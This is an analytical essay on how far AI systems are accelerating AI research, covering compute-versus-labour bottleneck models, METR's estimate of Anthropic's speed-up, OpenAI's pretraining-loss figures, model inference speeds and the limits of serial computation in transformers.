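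Suppose a research cycle takes four days of thought and four of waiting. If thought becomes 30 times faster, the cycle shrinks from eight days to 4.13, a speed-up of 1.9. Under Amdahl's law, the speed-up can never exceed 2, because the waiting still takes four days.

This assumes that researchers keep running the same experiments. Someone with 30 times as long to think about each run could choose experiments more carefully, stop hopeless ones early, or learn more from smaller models. The gain depends on how much computing power this extra thinking can replace.

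### A model with two inputs

Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with the formula

Y = (0.5 L^ρ + 0.5 K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is research output, L is research labour and K is computing power for experiments, each scaled so that today's level is 1. The number ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable. As ρ falls, the scarcer input matters more, and in the limit output equals the smaller of the two.

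ρ is often expressed as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company minimizing its costs will use about σ% more computing per employee.

With K fixed at 1, more labour has the following effect on output.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 30 times | 1,000 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
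| −0.25 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 32 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 10.5 | 266 | None |

At ρ = −1 the formula becomes 1/(0.5/L + 0.5), which is Amdahl's law for a job that is half thinking. It therefore gives the same 1.9 as the eight-day cycle. At ρ = 0 output is √(L × K). There is a limit only when σ is below 1, and it depends strongly on ρ. A limit of 2 would make automated research a modest improvement, while a limit of 16 would allow more than a decade of progress in a year.

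The limits also hold only if the company buys no more processors. At ρ = −1, a company with 30 times its original labour would almost double its output by doubling its computing power, so faster researchers would make processors more valuable.

### What companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers' labor, from the choices of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. If the companies responded by using much more computing per employee, the two inputs are probably good substitutes.

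Twenty-seven yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek give an estimate of 2.58 for σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour. At that value, a company uses 28% more computing per employee when wages rise 10% relative to the price of computing.

But the companies' models also grew enormously over the decade, and experiments may have to grow with them to reveal anything about the largest ones. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. They calculated this by dividing its research computing by the computing used to train its main models. The estimate was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

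Both estimates rest on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption. The first estimate is also sensitive to how they calculated the price of computing. When they used a different method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1.

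*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of research and development computing going to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A wrong ratio would do no harm if it stayed the same every year, but there is no public record that it did. Whitfill and Wu both co-wrote this later paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

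The value of σ matters most for whether AI research could run away with itself. Whitfill and Wu describe the quality of a company's algorithms, A, by

dA/dt = θ A^φ F^λ

where F is the research effort that labour and computing produce together and θ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for wasted effort when many researchers work in parallel, and φ measures whether progress makes further progress easier or harder. Once AI can do everything a human researcher does, better algorithms let the same processors run more AI researchers, so labour grows along with A.

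If σ is above 1, effort eventually grows in proportion to A, and algorithms improve explosively when φ + λ is more than 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of computing for experiments caps effort, and an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.8, for example, an explosion occurs only if σ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above 1 fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers would then have been enough to start an explosion.

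Whitfill pointed out to commenters that this analysis covers only the period after AI can fully replace researchers, and that substantial self-improvement might come earlier. A ceiling on effort also would not rule out a large temporary speed-up.

### A company with one week

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland consider what researchers would fail to do with far less time to think, which is easier to imagine than what they could do with far more. They compare three hypothetical companies with the same total computing, equal to 10 million years of work by an H100, a common AI processor.

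| Company | Time to think | Processors |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 week | 500 million |
| Normal | 1 year | 10 million |
| Automated | 50 years | 200,000 |

The automated company's researchers think 50 times faster than people, so they experience 50 years in one calendar year. To them, the normal company's 10 million processors would seem to do the work of 200,000. The automated company also has far more researchers than the normal company, while the slow company has fewer.

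Most people would expect the slow company to make much less progress than the normal one. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that these people should also expect the automated company to make correspondingly more. If time to think added almost nothing without extra computing power, the slow company would do almost as well as the normal one.

One test of this symmetry is to hold computing fixed in the two-input model and either multiply or divide labour by 50.

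| ρ | Fall in output with 1/50 of the labour | Rise in output with 50 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 25.5-fold | 2.0-fold |
| −0.25 | 11-fold | 4.5-fold |
| 0 | 7.1-fold | 7.1-fold |

The symmetry is exact only at ρ = 0. At ρ = −1, someone can consistently believe that the slow company would achieve almost nothing and that the automated company would achieve only twice as much as the normal one.

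That position requires today's companies to be near the point where extra labour stops helping, which would be quite a coincidence. The computing used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, and researchers kept making progress throughout. But this growth is weaker evidence if progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, because the frontier moved up as computing grew. If nobody had been allowed to train a model larger than those of 2012, extra processors might have stopped helping long ago. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ for the same reason.

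The slow company also has a handicap unrelated to thinking, because it must fit all its training runs into a week. Using 50 times as many processors can't make a run 50 times faster, since the processors have to keep exchanging data. A fairer comparison would give the company 200,000 processors for 50 years and spread its staff's 168 hours over that time, a little over three hours a year. That company would probably do better than the original slow company, so the original comparison exaggerates the value of time to think.

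On the other hand, any company would do badly at first if its resources changed this much, because its methods suit the old mix. The automated company would have decades of thinking time to develop new ones. The thought experiment makes a large gain from faster researchers more plausible, but it is too imprecise to show whether the gain would be fourfold or sevenfold.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

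From August to October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

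The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends on which models and methods are used. Other reasonable choices gave factors between 1.1 and 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, with no other change in pace. Including unreleased internal models makes that reading much harder to defend.

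METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably contributed to its start in late 2025. Readers can't check this guess because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers." According to Mowshowitz, the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, which might have shown how much a shortage of computing power was slowing research.

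Anthropic's own reports had been more cautious. In August the company told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic called a factor above 2 plausible in a private version, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. The public and private statements differ by much less than the uncertainty in the measurement.

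### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the rate of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers' work by much more, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find more efficient algorithms. If each contributes half of the progress and computing power grows at the same rate as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double.

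Those improvements need both labour and experiments. At ρ = 0, output grows as the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra put the required increase in labour at four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain. Cotra compares a gain of this size to having a researcher who lives through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is worth more than ten people who have to coordinate.

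The same reasoning can be reversed to estimate overall progress from a gain in labour. The table is again based on the assumptions that algorithms contribute half of normal progress and that computing keeps growing at its old rate.

| σ | Overall progress if labour rose fivefold | Overall progress if labour rose twelvefold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 2.58 | 1.9 | 3.2 |

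METR's factor of 1.9 fits a σ of 0.8 if the staff are right about their twelvefold gain, but it fits Whitfill and Wu's σ of 2.58 if the true gain is fivefold. We can't tell from the overall rate how serious the computing bottleneck is without also knowing how much faster the researchers work, and self-reports of that are unreliable. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

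Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI, according to METR's *Notes*. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued that this implies an individual gain of more than twofold, though others at METR disagreed. He reasoned that if coding had taken half of a researcher's time and the other half had been a strict bottleneck, nobody would have had a reason to write more than twice as much code. His argument holds only if the extra code is useful. Because code is now easier to produce, teams may instead be testing more ideas while finding good ones about as often as before.

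### OpenAI's loss record

A company can raise its benchmark scores by practising the tested skills. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a more basic measure, log-perplexity, and published the company's figures for it. Log-perplexity applies to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast amount of text.

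*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate log-perplexity, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and we look up the probability it gave to "chocolate". We do this for every token in a text, take the natural logarithm of each probability, average the results and drop the minus sign. A lower log-perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

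OpenAI measured its models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 nats per token for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

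The factor of seven is so large partly because the earlier period was so slow. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08, a gain that would take more than three years at 0.022 a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that little then changed until GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while most of OpenAI's progress came from training after pretraining. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) likewise argues that OpenAI focused on this later training, using a smaller model. Some of the recent acceleration may therefore reflect a return to pretraining.

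The measurement may also be unreliable. The sample of code was small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the figures don't correct for this, the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the recent fall look steeper.

A fall of 0.1 doesn't always mean the same improvement either. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the figure can't reach zero, and nobody knows the lowest possible value for this code. If it were 0.5, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove 37% of the avoidable error, but if it were 0.7, the same fall would remove 71%.

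Raschka would have liked to see the same figures plotted against the amount of computing used to train each model. The figures show that pretraining improved faster, but without that comparison they don't show whether this was because researchers found better methods or because OpenAI used more processors.

### Training runs and experiments

Industry estimates can be used to divide AI progress roughly between better algorithms and more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures suggesting that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability threefold a year in pretraining alone, and tenfold a year across all of training. The supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If training runs grow at the same rate, algorithms contribute about half of progress by the first figure and about two-thirds by the second.

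Cotra's estimate depends on how much of normal progress comes from algorithms. If the share is two-thirds instead of half, algorithms need to improve only 2.5 times as fast for the total rate of progress to double. At ρ = 0, that takes about six times the labour instead of nine.

Computing can be the scarce resource in AI research even if most progress comes from better algorithms, because a company may use far more computing on experiments than on training the final model. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a model of a given quality, so researchers can learn more from small experiments than before. But they may still need a larger run to discover the next improvement.

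### Forecasts of automated research

Forecasts of when AI will take over this research differ by years. In February 2026, METR published a simple model by Kwa that predicted 99% automation in about 2032. In November, the writer Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data. According to Mowshowitz, Todd projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to full automation by the end of that year. Kwa's forecast came before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which could explain part of the gap.

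Pachocki also thought rapid change was possible. According to overfeed.news, the OpenAI post states that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, similar to the one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027.

Mathematics is an imperfect guide to AI research. Checking a formal proof takes very little computing, so in the two-input model mathematics depends almost entirely on labour. Testing a new way to train models, however, takes a training run. The comparison works best for the parts of AI research that need almost as little computing to check, such as making a program run faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with such work and less with new model designs, which take more computing to test.

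### A faster process or a different one

Researchers at AI companies have reorganised their work, since agents now write much of the code that people used to. Forecasts of the pace also failed. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. But the forecasting method may still work, because Anthropic's index has so far followed a steeper line that can be extrapolated as before.

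That method would fail if AI research became self-sustaining, with progress speeding up even though the company added no people or processors. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this condition as a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. If each improvement leads to 0.8 times as much further improvement in the next development cycle, a gain of 10 points leads to gains of 8, then 6.4, and so on, for a total of 50 including the first 10. If the number stays above 1, the total grows without limit. Research can be fast with a number below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anybody sees progress accelerate, so a doubling of Anthropic's pace isn't enough to tell whether its number is above or below 1.

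In September 2026, before METR's assessment, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of the distance to the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. They calculated that each extra point on the Epoch index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%, doubling it about every five points. Reports from AI engineers since the arrival of coding agents suggested about 9%, or a doubling every eight points. The researchers thought the gain per point was rising.

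Even above the threshold, the acceleration might be temporary. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to an apple-picking robot that can reach only the low apples. The harvest speeds up sharply when the robot arrives, but people still have to pick the rest. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar "growth spurt" when AI can improve only one part of training. If two parts use equal amounts of computing and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, training as a whole becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Making that part a hundred times as efficient raises the overall figure only to 1.98, unless AI also learns to improve the other part.

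## What extra speed gives a mind

AI agents have sped up research mainly by doing parts of the work faster than people, but it is hard to say how much faster they think. Published comparisons range from no faster to nearly a billion times faster, mostly because they measure different things.

### Clock rates

The largest figures come from comparing hardware. A neuron needs about a millisecond to recover after it fires. *The Same Work Can Be Done in Many Different Ways*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that transistors can operate at 800 billion cycles a second, about 800 million times faster. A more common comparison uses the clock of a graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for running AI. It ticks about a billion times a second, and neurons fire up to a hundred times a second, which gives a ratio of ten million.

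In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil (2024) argued that such ratios mislead because no useful step of a model's work takes a single tick. On the A100, an Nvidia GPU, fetching data from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks. A language model's basic operation is multiplying tables of numbers. Even the smallest such multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks, and one large enough to keep the chip busy takes about 100 microseconds.

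A large model might have 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must run one after the other. At 100 microseconds each, the 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds, or 28 million ticks of the chip's clock, so the model can produce 50 tokens per second.

Several models have since produced far more than 50 tokens per second. Erdil's limit applies to chips running efficiently, and a company can exceed it by spreading each multiplication over many chips and leaving most of their capacity idle. If each of the 200 multiplications took 4.5 microseconds, the model could produce about 1,100 tokens per second.

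Erdil preferred to compare total arithmetic. By a common estimate, the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a model of that time needed between 10¹¹ and 10¹² per token. The brain's amount of arithmetic would therefore run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second, so by this measure the models were not faster than people. One reply objected that the brain figure describes the brain's own activity, and that another process might produce the same thoughts with far less arithmetic.

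In another reply, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed giving each of a model's 175 billion connections its own multiplier. They calculated that this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, the A100's successor, and could run a million times faster than the brain. Erdil doubted this, because a single chip with enough multipliers for a brain would cover about two square kilometres, and light would take several microseconds to cross it. The engineer suggested linking many smaller chips optically instead, but admitted that slower machines sharing their hardware would earn much more from the same silicon.

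### What sets the rate, and what it costs

Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so a model generates tokens one at a time. For each token, the chips also have to read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. If a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each and a chip reads 8 trillion bytes a second from memory, one pass through the weights takes 8.75 milliseconds, which limits the chip to about 114 tokens per second. Splitting the weights evenly across eight chips raises the limit to about 914, though the time they spend exchanging results lowers it somewhat.

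Cerebras, a chip company, avoids most of the reading of weights from separate memory by making chips the size of a dinner plate. As Er (2026) explains in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, each chip holds 44 gigabytes of memory next to its processing circuits, so the weights never leave the chip. Large models still need several chips. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights, which take up about 500 gigabytes at four bits each, so it needs at least twelve chips.

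The delay between chips then starts to matter. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, puts it at 3 microseconds between two of these chips. If each chip holds a block of consecutive layers, a token crosses about a dozen links, taking about 36 microseconds. If each of 60 layers had to send data to another chip and back, the crossings would take 360 microseconds, more than a third of the millisecond available per token at 1,000 tokens per second. Cerebras also uses speculative decoding, in which a quick method predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once.

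The table gives rates for a single stream of text in 2026. The figures for Claude come from Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, and from the newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Those for GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), the figure for Kimi from VentureBeat, and the last two from Hart's *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4* (2026).

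| Model | Service or chip | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | about 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Standard | 69 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ultrafast, on Cerebras | up to 750 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Cerebras | 981 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Cerebras CS-4 | 2,100–2,500 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Groq LPX | up to 3,431 |

The standard rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is calculated from OpenAI's statement that Ultrafast is up to 14 times faster. The two fastest models are also by far the smallest, so the table partly shows the trade-off between speed and quality.

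Once a chip has read a model weight, it can use that weight for a hundred customers' tokens at little more cost than for one. Serving many customers together makes each token cheap but makes every customer wait longer, so faster service is more expensive. Harris (2026) reports in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that Ultrafast generates tokens up to eight times faster than Standard on ordinary Nvidia GPUs. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists Ultrafast at $300 per million output tokens, six times Standard's $50. A stream running continuously at the top speed therefore costs 48 times as much per hour as a Standard one.

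For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast costs three times the Standard price until the end of February 2027 and six times after that. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers a smaller speed-up, of up to 2.5 times, for twice the price.

Whether the extra speed is worth the price depends on whether someone is waiting for the result. Suppose a job on GPT-6 Astra needs a million output tokens, and the Standard rate is 50 tokens per second. The job takes about five and a half hours at Standard and 42 minutes at Ultrafast, for an extra $250. That is about $51 per hour saved, which is cheap if an engineer would otherwise sit idle but a waste if the job could run overnight.

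### Three hundred times speech

People speak at about 150 words a minute, or roughly 3.3 tokens per second. A model that writes 1,000 tokens per second therefore produces text about 300 times as fast as a person speaks.

This doesn't mean the model thinks 300 times as fast as a person, because much human thought never becomes words. A chess player may look at a position for a minute and say only "knight to f5", which is less than a tenth of a token per second. A model may also need far more words than a person to reach the same conclusion, or may not reach it at all.

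A better measure is the time each takes to finish the same task. If a person needs time H, and a model has to write N tokens at r tokens per second and wait W for programs to run, the model is faster by a factor of

H/(N/r + W)

Suppose a person needs an hour for a job, and a model doing the same job writes 30,000 tokens and spends five minutes waiting. At 50 tokens per second, the model takes 15 minutes, so it is 4 times as fast as the person. At 1,000 tokens per second, it takes five and a half minutes and is about 11 times as fast. Writing 20 times faster makes the whole job less than three times as fast, because the wait is still five minutes.

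Cerebras's own tests show the same effect. On GDPval, a set of tasks from office professions, Er reports that Ultrafast made GPT-5.6 Sol 5.6 times faster from start to finish, with no loss of quality. If tokens came 14 times faster, Amdahl's law implies that token generation had taken up 88% of the original running time. Even instantaneous generation would then make these tasks only about 8.7 times faster.

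In the replies to Erdil, people who rejected the factor of ten million still expected AI to work 10 to 100 times faster than humans at tasks both can do. One imagined a future system founding a company and working at that rate when it didn't have to wait for anyone, such as when looking up tax law or drafting a job advertisement. Erdil largely accepted this but insisted that speed comparisons account for quality. GPT-4 took longer per token than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, but was faster at any problem that GPT-3.5 kept getting wrong.

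### A fast dog and a fast society

Writers on superintelligence have disagreed about how useful speed would be without such gains in quality. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), rates it most highly. He writes that a simulated human brain running 10,000 times faster than a biological one could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and that one running a million times faster could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. A thousand years is 8.76 million hours, and a millionth of that is 8 hours and 46 minutes. Bostrom distinguished this kind of superintelligence from two others, a large collection of minds working together and a mind of higher quality.

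Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, called a merely faster mind "weak superhumanity" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He thought stronger kinds of superhumanity would matter more, and asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

Speed multiplies a mind's rate of discovery. If a researcher has a one in a thousand chance each year of solving a problem, the expected wait is a thousand years, and a millionfold speed-up cuts it to under nine hours. But speed doesn't help if the rate is zero, as a dog's rate of discovering algebra presumably is.

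Carrying out a computation isn't the same as understanding it, even though any mind able to follow simple rules could in principle carry out any computation, given enough time and paper. Yudkowsky (2013) gives an example in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Someone who can't grasp linear algebra could in principle simulate a brilliant mathematician by hand on an endless paper tape, if somebody supplied the rules. The simulated mathematician would understand linear algebra, but the person doing the simulation still would not.

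Humans, unlike dogs, can build on what earlier generations wrote down, which favours Bostrom. People today have much the same brains as people a thousand years ago but can do many things that nobody could do then, so extra time did produce new abilities. An artificial mind that can keep and build on its results might gain in the same way, while one that starts afresh with every task would be more like the dog.

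The philosopher David Chalmers separated the two ideas in *The Singularity* (2010). An intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, could happen without a speed explosion, and the reverse is also possible. For the speed explosion, suppose that human-level machines take two years to design processors that are twice as fast. Running on those processors, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. The total is

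2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

and after four years the speed would be infinite. Chalmers did not expect this literally, because physics limits how fast a processor can be. A fixed delay also removes the infinity much sooner. If building each new generation takes half a year however fast the designers think, ten doublings take about nine years instead of four, and later ones arrive every six months. Speed still grows exponentially, but the date at which it becomes infinite has gone.

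In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a reply to Chalmers, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter imagined a society of simulated minds in a simulated world. If the minds and their surroundings become a thousand times faster, the inhabitants notice no change, except that the world outside their computer seems to slow down. Sandberg made the same point in his remark about everything speeding up equally. Hutter concluded that such a society is no more intelligent than before, although outsiders would see it racing ahead. But if one mind speeds up and its surroundings do not, it has longer to think before each move and may choose better ones.

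### An extra decade or extra people

Yudkowsky argued that the main difference between the eleventh century and the twenty-first is time, in the sense of a chance for events to happen one after another. He called this "serial causal depth". Nobody could have invented the jet aircraft at the same moment as the internal combustion engine, and the inventors of the transistor needed earlier discoveries about electricity.

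Neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve no more than about a hundred steps in sequence, though billions of neurons may take part in each. Computers can perform far more steps in sequence. If people had been talking without a break for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, the conversation would contain about 10¹² remarks. A single processor from 2013 could run a hundred times as many instructions, one after another, in a day.

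Parallel copies can't supply this kind of depth. Yudkowsky thought human science gains much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. He gave the example of Intel, which could have afforded far more researchers but did not double their number to get new chips twice as fast. This suggests that Intel expected most of its next discoveries to depend on earlier ones that its researchers had not yet made.

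His other example is the 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and "the World". More than 50,000 people took part over the internet, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Together they played much better than any of them would have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading his opponents' discussions, which makes the game much weaker evidence. The voters also had to explain their ideas to each other in words, whereas copies of one AI would all start with the same skill.

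At seventeen, Yudkowsky went around asking what would happen once computers did the research that made computers faster. By 2013 he no longer expected faster hardware to drive an intelligence explosion, because the serial speed of processors had hardly risen since 2004 and because he expected an AI to gain more from better algorithms or from spreading onto existing machines than from waiting for a new chip factory.

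He was right about clock speeds, which have risen little since then. But he also thought that better algorithms or more hardware could cut the number of steps in a thought, and the recent gains in tokens per second look much like what he described. The increase from 54 tokens per second to 750 came from a different arrangement of memory rather than a faster clock.

### Problems that copies cannot shorten

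Some calculations that look as though they must be done step by step can be done in parallel. Suppose a rule sends each of 1,000 states to another state, and someone wants to know where one state leads after 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps. One worker could follow the steps in order. A thousand workers, one for each state, could instead work out where every state leads after two steps, then four, then eight, and finish in twenty rounds because each round doubles the number of steps.

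The trick needs a worker for every possible state, so it fails when there are too many states. In 1999 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest published a puzzle in which the solver starts with the number 2, squares it, divides by a fixed number of 616 digits and keeps the remainder. The solver then repeats these steps on the remainder, almost 80 trillion times in all. There are far more possible remainders than atoms in the universe. Rivest expected the puzzle to last 35 years, allowing for faster computers. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after running one core of an ordinary processor for three and a half years. A thousand more of these processors would not have helped him, because each step needs the result of the one before. A rival team with hardware designed for fast squaring needed about two months.

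No one has proved that the puzzle has no shortcut, and anyone who could find the two prime factors of the 616-digit number could skip nearly all the squarings. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NC is the class of problems that a reasonable number of processors can solve together in very few rounds, as in the example with 1,000 states. Most theorists believe that P contains problems outside NC, called inherently serial problems, though no one has proved it. One candidate is computing the output of a large circuit of logic gates, each of which may depend on any of the earlier ones.

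### Reasoning steps in a transformer

This theory applies directly to language models. Nearly all of them are transformers, which process all the tokens of their input together in a fixed number of layers. A longer input adds work to each layer but does not add layers, so a single pass takes the same number of sequential steps for a page as for a book.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that this limits a single pass to problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), they worked out what changes when the model can write intermediate tokens and read them back before answering.

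| Intermediate tokens allowed, for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at most |
| Proportional to n | Also anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

A simple case is keeping track of five cups in a row while someone repeatedly rearranges them. A model with intermediate tokens can write down the order after every rearrangement. A model that has to answer at once must combine all the rearrangements in its fixed number of layers, which is probably impossible for long enough sequences. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Zhiyuan Li and colleagues tested small transformers on this and similar problems, and found that writing out the steps made those with few layers much more accurate.

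Running more copies does not remove the limit. If a thousand copies each make a single pass and then vote, the vote adds only one more gate of a kind that TC⁰ already allows. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), by Yuxi Liu and colleagues, extends the point to AI in general. It argues that some mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and planning is inherently serial, and that developers will therefore have to increase the number of sequential steps as well as the amount of parallel computing.

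All these results depend on unproven assumptions. Intermediate steps help with the five cups only if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class that allows slightly deeper circuits. They help with some problem in P only if TC⁰ is smaller than P, which is a weaker assumption. Liu and colleagues' result requires P to be larger than NC.

In autumn 2026, AI systems overturned some other well-known assumptions of complexity theory, including the exponential time hypothesis, whose refutation Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. That hypothesis concerned the total number of steps needed to solve certain very hard problems. Its refutation does not affect the assumptions about parallel computing, because a method that needs fewer steps in total may still have to take them one at a time. Even a proof that P differs from NP would not show that P differs from NC.

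The theorems also concern what some transformer could do on arbitrarily long inputs, and a trained model may never learn the right procedure. For the five cups, the number of layers needed grows only as the logarithm of the number of rearrangements, so a deep network could handle quite long sequences in one pass. In practice, written steps may help more because they are easier to learn than because they are strictly needed.

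These results concern the number of steps a model takes, not its speed. A slow model that writes the same tokens as a fast one reaches the same answer, only later. Speed gives a new ability when there is a deadline. If an answer needs 100,000 tokens, a model running at 50 tokens per second takes 33 minutes, and one running at 750 takes a little over two. Only the faster model can help an engineer who has to repair a failed system within ten minutes.

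### Returns to thinking time in games

Chess provides the longest record of how much extra computing steps help. In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories played versions of his chess machine Belle against each other, with each version looking a different number of half-moves (moves by one player) ahead. Looking one half-move further took roughly five or six times as much computing.

| Half-moves ahead | Rating | Gain |
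|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1235 | |
| 5 | 1570 | 335 |
| 6 | 1826 | 256 |
| 7 | 2031 | 205 |
| 8 | 2208 | 177 |
| 9 | 2328 | 120 |

On this scale, a lead of 200 points means scoring about 76% against the weaker player. Belle improved from a beginner to a master without any new knowledge of chess, which is good evidence that more computation can produce what looks like a different level of skill. But each step up took several times more computation than the last and gained less. The last step gained about 50 points for each doubling of thinking time. At that rate, a player who thinks ten times faster gains 166 points and scores 72% against its former self. Games between versions of one program also tend to exaggerate the benefit, because the versions share weaknesses.

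How much a mind gains from each extra step depends on the mind. Kasparov could consider perhaps two moves a second, yet in 1997 he came close to matching Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer that examined about 200 million positions a second (Yudkowsky gives two billion). According to Erdil, chess programs on home computers were then rated at 2400 to 2500. He argued that they could have played at Deep Blue's level with much more time per move.

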